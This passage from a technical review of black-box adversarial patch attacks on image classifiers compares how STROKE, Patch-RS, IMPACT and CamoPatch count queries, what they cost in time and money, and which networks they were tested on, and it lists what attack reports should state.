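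### What counts as one query

Authors also leave some queries out. One of the scattered-pixel baselines that Croce and colleagues built uses an extra query to check for success after every ten queries, and they don't count these checks. The baseline could therefore use up to 11,000 queries instead of 10,000. This favoured the baseline, which still did far worse than their own attack.

In STROKE's algorithm, as Gupta and colleagues print it, an image stays in the batch until all 25 proposals for a stroke are finished, even if an early one fools the classifier. The reported count stops at the first success, so up to 24 further queries go uncounted. On VGG-16, where the mean count is 176 queries, these could add as much as 14%. A later proposal can also replace the successful image, because the search keeps the image with the lowest probability for the true class, which the classifier may still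 label correctly. Stopping at the first success and saving that image would avoid both problems.

### Queries and running time

In Gupta and colleagues' rerun, STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image, Patch-RS took 0.77 and IMPACT took 22.53. Dividing by the mean number of queries gives 0.3 milliseconds per query for STROKE, 0.5 for Patch-RS and 27 for IMPACT. All three attacked a ResNet-50 on the same card, so the classifier can account for only about 1% of IMPACT's time. The rest must come from the evolutionary search and the way the program is written.

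For a local test, running time is the measure that matters. Attacking 500 images would take about three hours with IMPACT, six and a half minutes with Patch-RS and two minutes with STROKE. These times depend on the hardware and on running many images at once. CamoPatch took 440 seconds per image, but it ran on an older GPU and used a full 10,000 queries, so that figure doesn't show how its search would compare on an H200.

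For a paid service, the number of queries matters more. If 1,000 queries cost one dollar, the same 500 images would cost about $400 with STROKE, $420 with IMPACT and $780 with Patch-RS. IMPACT's search is slower than Patch-RS's, but it sends 718 fewer queries per image, so it finishes first if each answer takes longer than about 30 milliseconds.

That calculation assumes that the tester sends one query at a time. Patch-RS requires this because each proposal depends on whether the last one helped. STROKE's 25 proposals for a stroke all start from the same image, so a tester could send them together, as they could with a generation of candidates in IMPACT. If the service allows parallel queries, the waiting time depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of queries, although the bill stays the same.

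### Which classifiers the evidence covers

The published results for Patch-RS, IMPACT, STROKE and CamoPatch cover seven ordinary ImageNet networks. The table lists untargeted results only, with the year each network's paper appeared.

| Network | Year | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2015 | All four |
| ResNet-50 | 2016 | All four |
| DenseNet-121 | 2017 | Patch-RS, STROKE |
| ViT-B/16 | 2020 | All four |
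| DeiT-B | 2021 | Patch-RS, STROKE |
| Swin-B | 2021 | STROKE |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2022 | STROKE |

The defended networks are adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2, and BagNet with PatchGuard. So even the tests from October 2026 include no design newer than 2022, and all the networks were trained on the same 1,000 classes.

Image-text classifiers such as CLIP compare a photograph with a written description of each class and choose the closest match, so they can handle classes they weren't specifically trained to recognize. A score-based search can use the similarity between the photograph and each description as a score. *CLIPure* (2025) uses Square Attack to test a defence that cleans up CLIP's internal representation of an image. One version of the defence, CLIPure-Cos, kept only 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels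 out of 255. The paper reports that another version, CLIPure-Diff, held up against the same kind of attack.

Random search can therefore defeat at least one defended image-text classifier. But Square Attack makes small changes across the whole image, so this result doesn't show how many queries a patch would need. That number would also depend on the descriptions the tester writes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong description, and a set of 1,000 similar descriptions contains many more close alternatives than a set of ten very different ones. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* used about 6,000 queries per patch, but it attacked models that recommend driving actions.

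### What a report should state

A reader can compare two query counts only if both reports give the following:

- the network, its exact weights and clean accuracy, the preprocessing and the numerical precision;
- how the tester chose the images, and how many the attack was run on;
- the coverage limit for each image, and the highest coverage among the successes;
- the query budget, which queries count towards it, and whether the attack plans its steps around it;
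- the success rate, the median, and the mean both with failures at the full budget and for successes only;
- the number of random seeds and restarts, and how the tester combined them;
- the running time, with the hardware and batch size;
- which baseline results the tester measured and which came from other papers.
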